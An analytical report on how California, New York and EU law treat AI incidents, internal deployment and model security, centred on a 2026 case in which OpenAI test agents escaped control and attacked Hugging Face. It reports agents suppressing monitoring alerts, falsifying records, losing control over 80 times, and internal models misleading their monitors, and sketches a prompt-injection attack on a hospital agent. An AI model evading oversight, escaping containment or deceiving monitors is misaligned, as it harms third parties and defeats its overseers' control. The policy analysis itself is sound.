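At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow was clearly right about the three categories that depend on harm. Whether the hack met the deception category was a judgement call, and he made it 16 days before the outside investigators published their evidence about falsified records. No court has interpreted the deception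 clause.

A later episode looks closer to what the clause describes. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Agents doing ordinary work are not being evaluated, but OpenAI would still have had to decide whether these agents had used deception and whether the catastrophic risk had increased. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

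The legislature's findings say that reporting should keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks", but a category that applies only after an injury can do little of that. The argument for a narrow definition is that developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, and if they had to report every success, they might test less or overwhelm the state with trivial reports. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. The state's first annual summary of incidents, due from January 2027, will cover only critical safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. On the state's reading of the law, the Hugging Face break-in does not qualify for inclusion.

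### Triggers and deadlines elsewhere

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered more kinds of incidents than California's law. Developers would have had to report an incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which Winshell notes could include a model acting without a user's request or escaping human control. The Hugging Face break-in would very probably have qualified. But the act was later amended, and its list of incidents is now apparently much the same as California's, so developers would probably not have to report a similar break-in under it either.

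The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines that range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. A serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a cyberattack, has a five-day deadline even if nobody is injured. The break-in seems to fit that category, but the AI Act does not cover models used only for research before they reach the market, and an internal research model did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

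| Rules | Trigger closest to the break-in | First report due | Would they have covered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | 15 days | No, according to the state; arguable |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Evidence of increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Very probably |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | 72 hours | Probably not |
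| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Probably for GPT-5.6 Sol; unclear for the research model |

California also has a 24-hour reporting deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This deadline does not make the law cover more events, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

The shorter deadlines would have made little difference once OpenAI knew what had happened. It linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on July 20 and went public the next day, sooner than any of these rules except the 24-hour one would have required. Requiring OpenAI to report the compromise it discovered on July 5 might have helped more. Under a 72-hour deadline, a regulator would have heard by July 8, three days before the attack began, but California's 15-day deadline would have allowed the report to arrive as late as July 20, a week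 after the attack ended. Even with an early report, a regulator might not have understood the warning any better than OpenAI's own staff did.

### Attempts to change the law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

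That proposal would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare breach. It would apply before anyone was harmed, since the conduct only has to be capable of compromising information. But it is limited to third parties, so it would not count the July 19 incident by itself, in which OpenAI's agents took control of parts of the company's own infrastructure. It might also not cover hijacking a public website if the agents never came close to accessing confidential information.

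Some observers suspected a commercial motive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident*, reports a concern that the new rules would hinder OpenAI's competitors. Darren Kimura, a chief executive he interviewed, pointed out that large companies can absorb costs that smaller ones may not. OpenAI said its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Whether the suspicion is justified depends partly on who would have to comply. If the monitoring duty applied only to developers with revenues above $500 million, as most of SB 53 does, it would mainly burden OpenAI and its largest rivals. A small company training a very large model would have good reason to complain if the duty covered every frontier developer, as incident reporting already does.

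Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law but thought more work remained. By September he was more critical of the veto, telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's text supports him, although as its author and a candidate for Congress he had an interest in saying so. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Such incidents included those in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request.

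California does not appear to have amended its definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. The safety standards that Governor Newsom's administration recommended in November would need new legislation.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

The states had no reporting violation to pursue, so they turned to older laws. In early August, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), the state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records and warned that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

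California sued on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal bases on its first page, the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in any industry. Public nuisance is an old doctrine that lets the state act against conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. Neither depends on a model's size or a minimum number of deaths.

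Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring while it broke its internal policies. The complaint states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses it of obstructing the state's investigation by withholding details of these cases.

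OpenAI's account differs from these allegations on at least one point. The complaint alleges that OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control, whereas OpenAI says its own alert on July 19 started the investigation that led to the discovery. Both sides can use OpenAI's technical report to argue over whether the harm was foreseeable. Bonta can point to the decision not to stop the test in June and to its resumption on July 7. OpenAI can reply that it fixed the flaws it had found, and that the agents then escaped through another that nobody knew about. The court may have to decide how specifically OpenAI needed to foresee the harm, since it is easier to predict that some agent will escape than that hundreds will jointly attack a particular company.

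The nuisance claim is probably the more ambitious one. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld an order requiring three companies that had promoted lead paint to pay for removing it from homes. Lead paint was a lasting hazard in many homes, while the July attack had one main victim and ended within days. Bonta therefore has to persuade the court that the hazard is how OpenAI continues to test its models, which the complaint says endangers any computer connected to the internet. The 80 losses of control matter because they could help show a continuing hazard, though the complaint's opening pages don't explain how serious most of them were. The claim about misleading promises is more conventional and will depend on what OpenAI told the public and what its staff knew at the time.

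Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct. A court order could go well beyond SB 53, for instance by requiring particular safeguards during testing. But it would bind only OpenAI, and other developers would have to guess what the ruling meant for them.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the attorney general's office.

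## Does the law reach models that a company uses only internally?

California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. The EU's AI Act probably covers some internal use, though how much is unclear. But several important duties begin only when a company releases a model, and the company usually decides when a model it keeps in-house needs a new risk assessment.

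### Why internal use can be riskier than release

Companies often use a model themselves well before they sell it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. METR estimated in early 2026 that the leading internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones. Some models are never released. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

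Models used inside a company often have fewer safeguards than public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters and usage limits, but their own researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Internal models can also have much broader access. Customers use a public model through a narrow interface that keeps logs, whereas an internal model may read the company's private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite the model's standing instructions and could make it act harmfully, either deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

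Outsiders have little chance of noticing a problem with an internal model. Users complain about a public model's faults, researchers test it and journalists write about it, but none of them can see a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper add that internal use shapes what the public later receives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reported in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code.

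Using a model only internally removes some dangers, because the users are employees the company knows and a stranger cannot ask the model for help with a weapon. The main remaining dangers are theft, misuse by insiders and loss of control. These depend more on what the model can access than on how many people use it.

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps. First, it is often unclear which internal uses a law covers. Second, assessments capture a model at one moment, while internal models keep changing. Third, regulators lack information about which models exist and what they can do. Kwon and Casper trace these gaps to product-safety law, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product and then sells it.

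### What counts as deployment in the United States

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party, according to the text AGORA reproduces. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A developer therefore does not have to publish a transparency report on a model that it uses only internally.

Other duties in SB 53 do not depend on deployment. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. Kwon and Casper found nearly identical provisions in the RAISE Act, which applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

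Both laws require the developer to explain in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours it runs, or how much the company relies on its work. In California, this ambiguity matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest when they call it critical, because the phrase affects only the review before a decision to use the model. The duties to manage risks from internal use and to send summaries have no such qualifier. Still, a company could put off the review by describing a model as experimental while hundreds of its engineers rely on it every day.

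The federal bill in the comparison, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), has not passed Congress. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and prohibit anyone from deploying a system trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part. The bill defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so the prohibition would not apply to a model that stays inside the company.

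Kwon and Casper overstate the gap when they conclude that the bill has no enforcement mechanism for internal models. Section 4(a) requires every covered developer to participate and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company becomes a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to start training a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Section 4(c) sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for breaching this duty, whether or not the company has deployed anything. A developer could argue that a purely internal model is not "for use in" commerce, but that would be a dispute about whether the bill covers the developer, rather than whether it can be enforced.

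### When the EU's AI Act applies

The AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name, so the answer depends on several provisions read together. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is roughly a model plus the software, tools and permissions that let it do things. The Act applies to a provider that "puts into service" a system, and under Article 3(11) this includes supplying the system "for own use in the Union". A company that builds a research assistant only for its staff in Paris has therefore probably put a system into service.

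For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to "placing on the market", which sounds like a sale. But Recital 97 says that if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. (Recitals are explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.) Pistillo argues that this would cover most internal use of such models, since a model can do little without tools, but still calls the overall question open. Kwon and Casper adopt the argument.

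Recital 97 also contains an exception that Kwon and Casper do not discuss. The duties for models do not apply if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use likewise counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for third parties, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. This interpretation is not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on it.

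A model that screens applicants for jobs in the Paris office would be covered, because it affects their rights. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that writes code for training the company's next model. The developer could argue that its engineers would manage without it, only more slowly. But the more of its code the company leaves to AI, the less convincing this argument becomes. The exception also applies regardless of how dangerous the model is, so an extremely capable model could fall outside the rules because the company's products do not depend on it.

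Two further exclusions concern research. One of them, in Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. It does not cover work that the model itself does. Pistillo reads the exclusion as ending when internal use begins.

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company built and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts such research with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance per year. By analogy, the exclusion would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a model that finds ways to use the company's chips more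 efficiently.

Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still serves pure science, so a project's size is a poor guide to whether its aims are purely scientific. Its stated purpose is not much better, since a general discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product. But the word "sole" keeps the exclusion narrow, so a company could hardly use it for a general model that also writes its software and legal memos.

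Geography may matter more than these definitions. Most of the best-known developers are American, and it is unclear how courts will interpret the Act's phrase "in the Union". The Act can apply to a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output, for example when a model in San Francisco produces research for colleagues in Paris. If the model and everyone who uses its output are in California, the EU has little basis for applying the Act.

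### A model that changes every day

Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that its developer assesses in January and then alters every day. Suppose this happens in 2027, when the RAISE Act is in force. On January 11 a large developer assesses a new coding model and concludes that it cannot carry out a research project alone. Staff in California, New York and Paris start using it. Every night the developer trains it a little more on company code, and on February 8 it lets the model launch small training runs. By March 31, though no single change looked dramatic, the model is running experiments unsupervised all weekend.

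California's SB 53 requires the developer to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, though the developer can choose another reasonable schedule. The developer's own framework determines when it makes an assessment. If the framework does not call for a new one, the state may learn nothing new from one quarter to the next. The yearly review of the framework concerns the company's rules, so it might not cover the model.

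SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Kwon and Casper worry that a company could dismiss each small change as immaterial. The gap is wider for a model used only in-house. The disclosures are transparency reports, which are due only on deployment, so even a change that the company considered substantial would not require one. New York's rules appear to work the same way.

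The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a new assessment, assuming the Act covers the model and the developer has signed the code. According to Kwon and Casper, developers must update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, and the code gives "access to additional tools" as an example. The new permission on February 8 would be a strong reason for an update. It is less clear whether the nightly training would require a reassessment, because the developer must reassess the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe the changes have materially undermined its earlier case for safety, and it makes that judgement itself. The Commission could disagree and evaluate the model, but it would first have to know about the model.

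Two newer proposals would take part of this decision away from the company. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill dated July 22, 2026, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside verifier, whose work would cover internal use. The verifier would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. The bill also drops the word "extensively", so developers would have to explain how they decide to use any frontier model internally.

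California's SB 27, which a state senator introduced in December 2026, would instead bar the largest developers from using a model to automate frontier AI research for a set period after its weights last changed (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). During that period they could still train it, test it, use it for safety and security work, and serve it to customers. The rule would start in April 2027, shortly after the events in the example. Had it applied, every night of training would have restarted the waiting period, so the company would have had to stop altering the model before using it for research. The step on February 8 would not have restarted the period, because new permissions do not change the weights. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

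| Rules | When is a new assessment due? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, if they cover the model | Probably in February, when the model gets new permissions | The developer, subject to the Commission |
| California SB 53 | When the developer's framework calls for one | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | When the developer's framework calls for one | The developer |
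| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation bill | No fixed date | The Department of Energy, through its testing programme |
| FRONTIER bill | At least every six months | The outside verifier |
| California SB 27 (bill) | No assessment, but a waiting period after each change to the weights | The legislature |

### What regulators can find out

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. A regulator cannot tell whether a law applies to a model without knowing how much computation went into it and what the company does with it, but the regulator often cannot demand this information until it knows that the law applies. New York's registration system will identify the companies but not their internal models.

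The problem is real but easy to exaggerate, because only a few companies can train models of this size, and regulators know their names. It is harder for regulators to know which model to ask about, and when. A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by asking every large developer each month for a list of its internal models, if it had the power to ask.

The EU has a similar rule, which gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk. However, the Commission's FAQ describes this duty as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that plans to keep its model in-house might send no notice if it believes that internal use does not count as placing it on the market.

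Kwon and Casper also argue that the AI Office will mostly see a company's general framework for internal models, because the company must submit the detailed report on each model only when it places that model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their view that most internal use counts as placing a model on the market, which would make the detailed report due in those cases too.

### The case against wider coverage

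In ordinary research, a team may train dozens of variants of a model in a week and throw most of them away. Because SB 53 counts the original training run towards the threshold, even a slightly altered copy of a frontier model is a frontier model. If each variant needed a full assessment before anyone could use it, researchers would spend much of their time on paperwork and put off other work, including some safety research.

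Research is also difficult to separate from use. When a model helps to build its successor, it is doing useful work for the company, and the company is learning how to improve it. A broad exemption for research would let companies label almost any internal use as research, while a narrow one would subject harmless experiments to the law. Kwon and Casper accept that the categories overlap, and they offer no definition that would settle every case.

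Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Details of how a developer trains and tests a model would be valuable to competitors, and a government office that collected them would become a target for hackers. Kwon and Casper reply that other industries have managed to give regulators this kind of access. American nuclear regulators have inspectors on site, and drug companies submit detailed plans to the Food and Drug Administration before they begin trials. But those agencies took a long time to build their expertise and secure facilities, and California's Office of Emergency Services would need both. The need to protect trade secrets is a good reason to keep the information confidential, but it does not show that regulators should go without it.

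### Possible remedies

Kwon and Casper set out several ways to decide which models a law covers, without endorsing one. Duties could begin when the company relies on a model for important work, or when the model can reach sensitive systems or runs with fewer safeguards. In the example, they would have begun by February 8 at the latest. But the company would have to report these facts, and regulators could not easily check them. Legislators could instead set a numerical threshold, such as the total computation a company can use to run a model before it has to comply. That is easier to verify and harder to game, but it could cover a model that does a lot of harmless work and miss one that does a small amount of dangerous work.

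The law could also require a new assessment after certain events, such as a model deceiving its overseers in a test or being given a more sensitive task. This would suit models that change gradually, but companies might train their models to pass the tests, and regulators would have to keep the list of events up to date. Another option is continuous oversight, in which companies record every modification and regulators periodically inspect the records. This would deal best with the nightly training in the example, but it would cost the most and would work only if the inspectors understood the records.

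Kwon and Casper suggest addressing regulators' lack of information by building on California's confidential summaries and also requiring the underlying test data and methods. A company might write in its summary that a model "showed limited autonomy", whereas the data would show how often the model completed a task alone. This seems the easiest of the changes because the reporting channel already exists, though the state would still need people who could interpret the results.

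None of this would achieve much without penalties. The paper mentions fines that rise with revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal models, and a ban on releasing models until the company's internal use complies. Someone also has to discover the violation, and for internal models that may have to be an employee.

### If the strongest models stay inside

What the law requires for internal models became a more pressing question in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people but did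 not name them, so it is hard to judge how widespread these views are.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Mills's sources give some support for this view, since they said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it.

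Most of SB 53 would still apply to a developer that withheld these models. The developer would need a framework, and it would have to send summaries and report critical safety incidents. The deception category of incident, for example, applies whether or not the company has released the model. But the developer would not have to publish a transparency report, and its summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so the public could end up knowing less about the most capable models than about others.

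Some people see a middle course in which companies keep their strongest models internal and offer products based on them in fields such as science and mathematics. Suppose a drug company sends a developer a list of diseases, and the developer's staff use an internal model to design molecules to treat them. In the EU, the model would probably count as placed on the market, because the service depends on it. In California, the developer could argue that it had sold molecules and had never made the model available to anyone. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed under SB 53, but if it did, the developer would not have to publish a transparency report.

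Withholding models would also weaken one of the penalties that Kwon and Casper suggest, a ban on release. Such a ban puts pressure on a company that wants to sell its next model, but it would matter much less to one that had already decided to keep that model for itself, unless the ban extended to its other products.

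## Who is obliged to keep frontier models secure?

In the EU, a developer that keeps its strongest model in-house still has a legal duty to protect it from theft, though the law requires only "adequate" protection. California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights and to do what they describe. Neither law sets a specific standard for preventing a model under test from accessing other people's computers. Companies whose systems an AI agent can reach depend mainly on older cybersecurity and data-protection law.

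Security includes protecting a model's weights from theft, keeping agents where they are supposed to run, and protecting customers' files, and a company can be good at one of these and bad at another. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although there is no report that anyone stole OpenAI's weights. An agent can also leak a customer's files while running where it is supposed to.

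### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot switch the copy off. Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The article does not specify which attackers the protection must withstand. A recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that providers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and mentions securing algorithms, servers and data sets as well as weights.

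The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) spells out this duty in more detail. A developer that signs must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out, including at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. An appendix lists 25 objectives and measures for achieving each. For example, the developer should keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, run background checks on staff who could access them, and review at least every six months who has access. The developer can replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same objective, but must justify the change in its report to the AI Office.

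The developer still sets its own security goal, which leaves part of the gap in the duty to keep models secure. The code limits this choice somewhat, because the goal must take the model's capabilities into account and the remaining risk from theft must be acceptable. The developer is the first to judge whether that risk is acceptable, subject to the Commission's oversight. The code's provisions for checking security are weaker. It calls for outside security reviews if the company's internal expertise is inadequate, but a company is unlikely to judge its own expertise inadequate.

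The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model. However, the exemption also removes the code's security measures against a model copying itself out of the company. The code does not explain how to compare two models that are good at different things.

SB 53 requires much less. According to AGORA, a large developer's framework must describe how it approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Developers sometimes still store weights on laptops, says the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. If thieves copied the weights from a researcher's laptop, the Commission could ask whether allowing them to be stored there was adequate, while California's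 Attorney General would have to ask whether the developer's framework had ruled it out. If it had not, the theft alone would not show that the developer broke SB 53.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates SB 53's security provisions as "partial" because they do not specify a threat model, meaning which attackers and methods a defence must withstand. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues more broadly that a developer could admit to doing essentially nothing about a risk and still comply. Few companies, however, would want to publish such an admission about the security of their main asset.

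Attackers can also read the description a developer must publish, so SB 53 allows redactions. The developer must still keep the unredacted text for five years and, as far as possible, explain why it removed each part. This should help an investigator after a theft, but customers and researchers may learn very little beforehand.

Whether a security rule applies depends on what is accessed and how. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using its models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among its most capable models, which the contractors could use for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights, so SB 53's clause on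 weights does not address this kind of failure, but the EU code does because it covers unauthorised access to a model.

A thief might also prefer the methods behind a model to the model itself. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and notes that some of it could leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The EU recital mentions algorithms, but SB 53's clause covers only unreleased weights.

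### What a definite standard looks like

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company. They then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

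| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | How companies and experts use it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Rarely a goal for frontier models |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Google's baseline, with additions it calls "2+" |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Google's recommendation for models that greatly speed up AI research |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Google's recommendation for models that fully automate AI research; roughly Anthropic's recommendation to the industry for some dangerous capabilities |
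| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | A task force wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029 |

The levels are more definite than "adequate" because they can be tested. A company that claims SL3 could hire a team with the skills and budget of a criminal syndicate to try to break in. If the team got in, that would show the company was not secure, though a failed attempt would not prove that it was. RAND also listed concrete measures for each level, which it described as preliminary benchmarks rather than a compliance regime.

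Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows RAND's goals but not those benchmarks. It recommends level 2+ for models that would substantially help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation. For biological weapons, Google reasons that the people who would gain most from the model's help probably couldn't steal it. But a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish or sell them.

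Google's framework describes its measures as "generally aligned with" RAND's security levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised that phrase as a vague qualifier in an earlier version, and it remains in the current one. Google can also proceed without the recommended level if it judges its security adequate for other reasons, such as matching the security other developers apply to similar models. If every developer relied on that clause, each could point to the others and none would have to improve.

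Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Its recommendations include security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could help design novel biological weapons or automate AI research. Anthropic declines to commit to these recommendations unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's earlier policy promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place, but the company now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Anthropic does commit to maintaining or improving its existing protections, whose security standard it defined in 2025 as being highly protected against non-state attackers.

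Neither document certifies that the company has reached a given RAND level. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", who keep adapting. OpenAI lists stricter controls for its most capable models, such as isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of weights. The list is useful, but an outsider cannot tell from it which attackers these measures would stop.

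A definite security standard can be demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The developer would keep its model weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, inside an enclave that can send out data only slowly. If the weights take up a terabyte and the enclave can send 100 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take about 116 days, even if every other defence failed. The same limit would make it hard to train one model across several sites.

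Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help. Anthropic doubts that isolated networks are feasible within the next year or two. But SL5 is mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research, and Anthropic considers such automation plausible as early as the start of 2027. If both estimates are right, a model could need this level of protection well before anyone could provide it.

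### Containing a model under test

None of the frontier statutes specifies how a developer must isolate a model during a dangerous test. The closest measure in the EU's code calls for sandboxes, but its stated purpose is to stop a model from copying itself out, which OpenAI's agents are not reported to have done. The code also requires signatories to keep systemic risks, including loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks, at an acceptable level, so the Commission could argue that poor containment breaches this broader duty. It would first have to show that the Act covers the model, which is uncertain if the company uses the model only for research.

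It may not even be clear who is responsible for containing a model. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems without authorisation during tests. The company had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, but an outside organisation ran the test environment and had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of that environment.

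Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the sandbox should have no internet access and connect only to the model. Before a test, the organisation should have the model try to escape under close supervision, and should confirm that the task is solvable, since some tasks in OpenAI's test were not. During the test, a monitor should stop any run that goes out of bounds. These rules are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them for its own partners, and other companies' partners do not have to follow them. If an agent attacks someone else's computer, the owner normally cannot enforce a contract between two other companies.

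That owner would probably turn to negligence law. Courts consider an industry's customs when deciding what care is reasonable, but they are not bound by them. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Most tugs did not carry such radios, but the court held the tugs' owner liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend a badly sealed sandbox merely by showing that its competitors' sandboxes were no better. Now that Anthropic has published its practices, a developer that ignores them will also find it harder to argue that nobody knew what to do.

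Negligence law also leaves a gap, because American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses when the defendant has not injured anyone or damaged property. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. A company that spends $2 million investigating a break-in and resetting passwords might be refused compensation for the same reason, unless it persuades a court that interference with its data counts as property damage.

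Data-security law helps even less, because it mostly requires a company to protect information it holds. California's Civil Code, for example, requires businesses to use reasonable security for the personal information they keep. If someone else's agent breaks into a company's systems, the victim is the one that has to explain its security under this rule.

### Protecting the customer

Suppose a French hospital buys an AI agent that reads incoming email and books appointments, and gives it access to patients' records. A software supplier built the agent and runs it on a model that a developer hosts. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone sends the hospital an email with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and forwards patients' records to the attacker. The developer could have trained the model to resist the attack better, the supplier could have prevented the agent from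 sending records outside the hospital, and the hospital could have denied the agent access to the records.

Two EU laws divide the security duties in this example, though neither was written mainly for AI agents. The Cyber Resilience Act regulates software and hardware products that connect to a device or network. It makes the manufacturer responsible for designing them securely, fixing vulnerabilities and checking third-party components. NIS2, a directive that each member state must turn into national law, covers organisations in important sectors, such as hospitals and cloud providers. These organisations must manage the risks to their own networks, including risks from their suppliers.

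| | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main dates | Reporting from September 11, 2026; most other duties from December 11, 2027 | National laws due by October 17, 2024 |
| Developer with a hosted model | Covered if the model is the back end of the developer's own product, such as an app | Probably covered as a cloud service |
| Software supplier | Covered as manufacturer if it sells a product, but not for a purely web-based service | Covered if it counts as, for example, a cloud or managed service provider |
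| Hospital | No duties as a user | Covered, usually if medium-sized or larger |
| First warning to authorities | 24 hours after learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours after learning of a significant incident |

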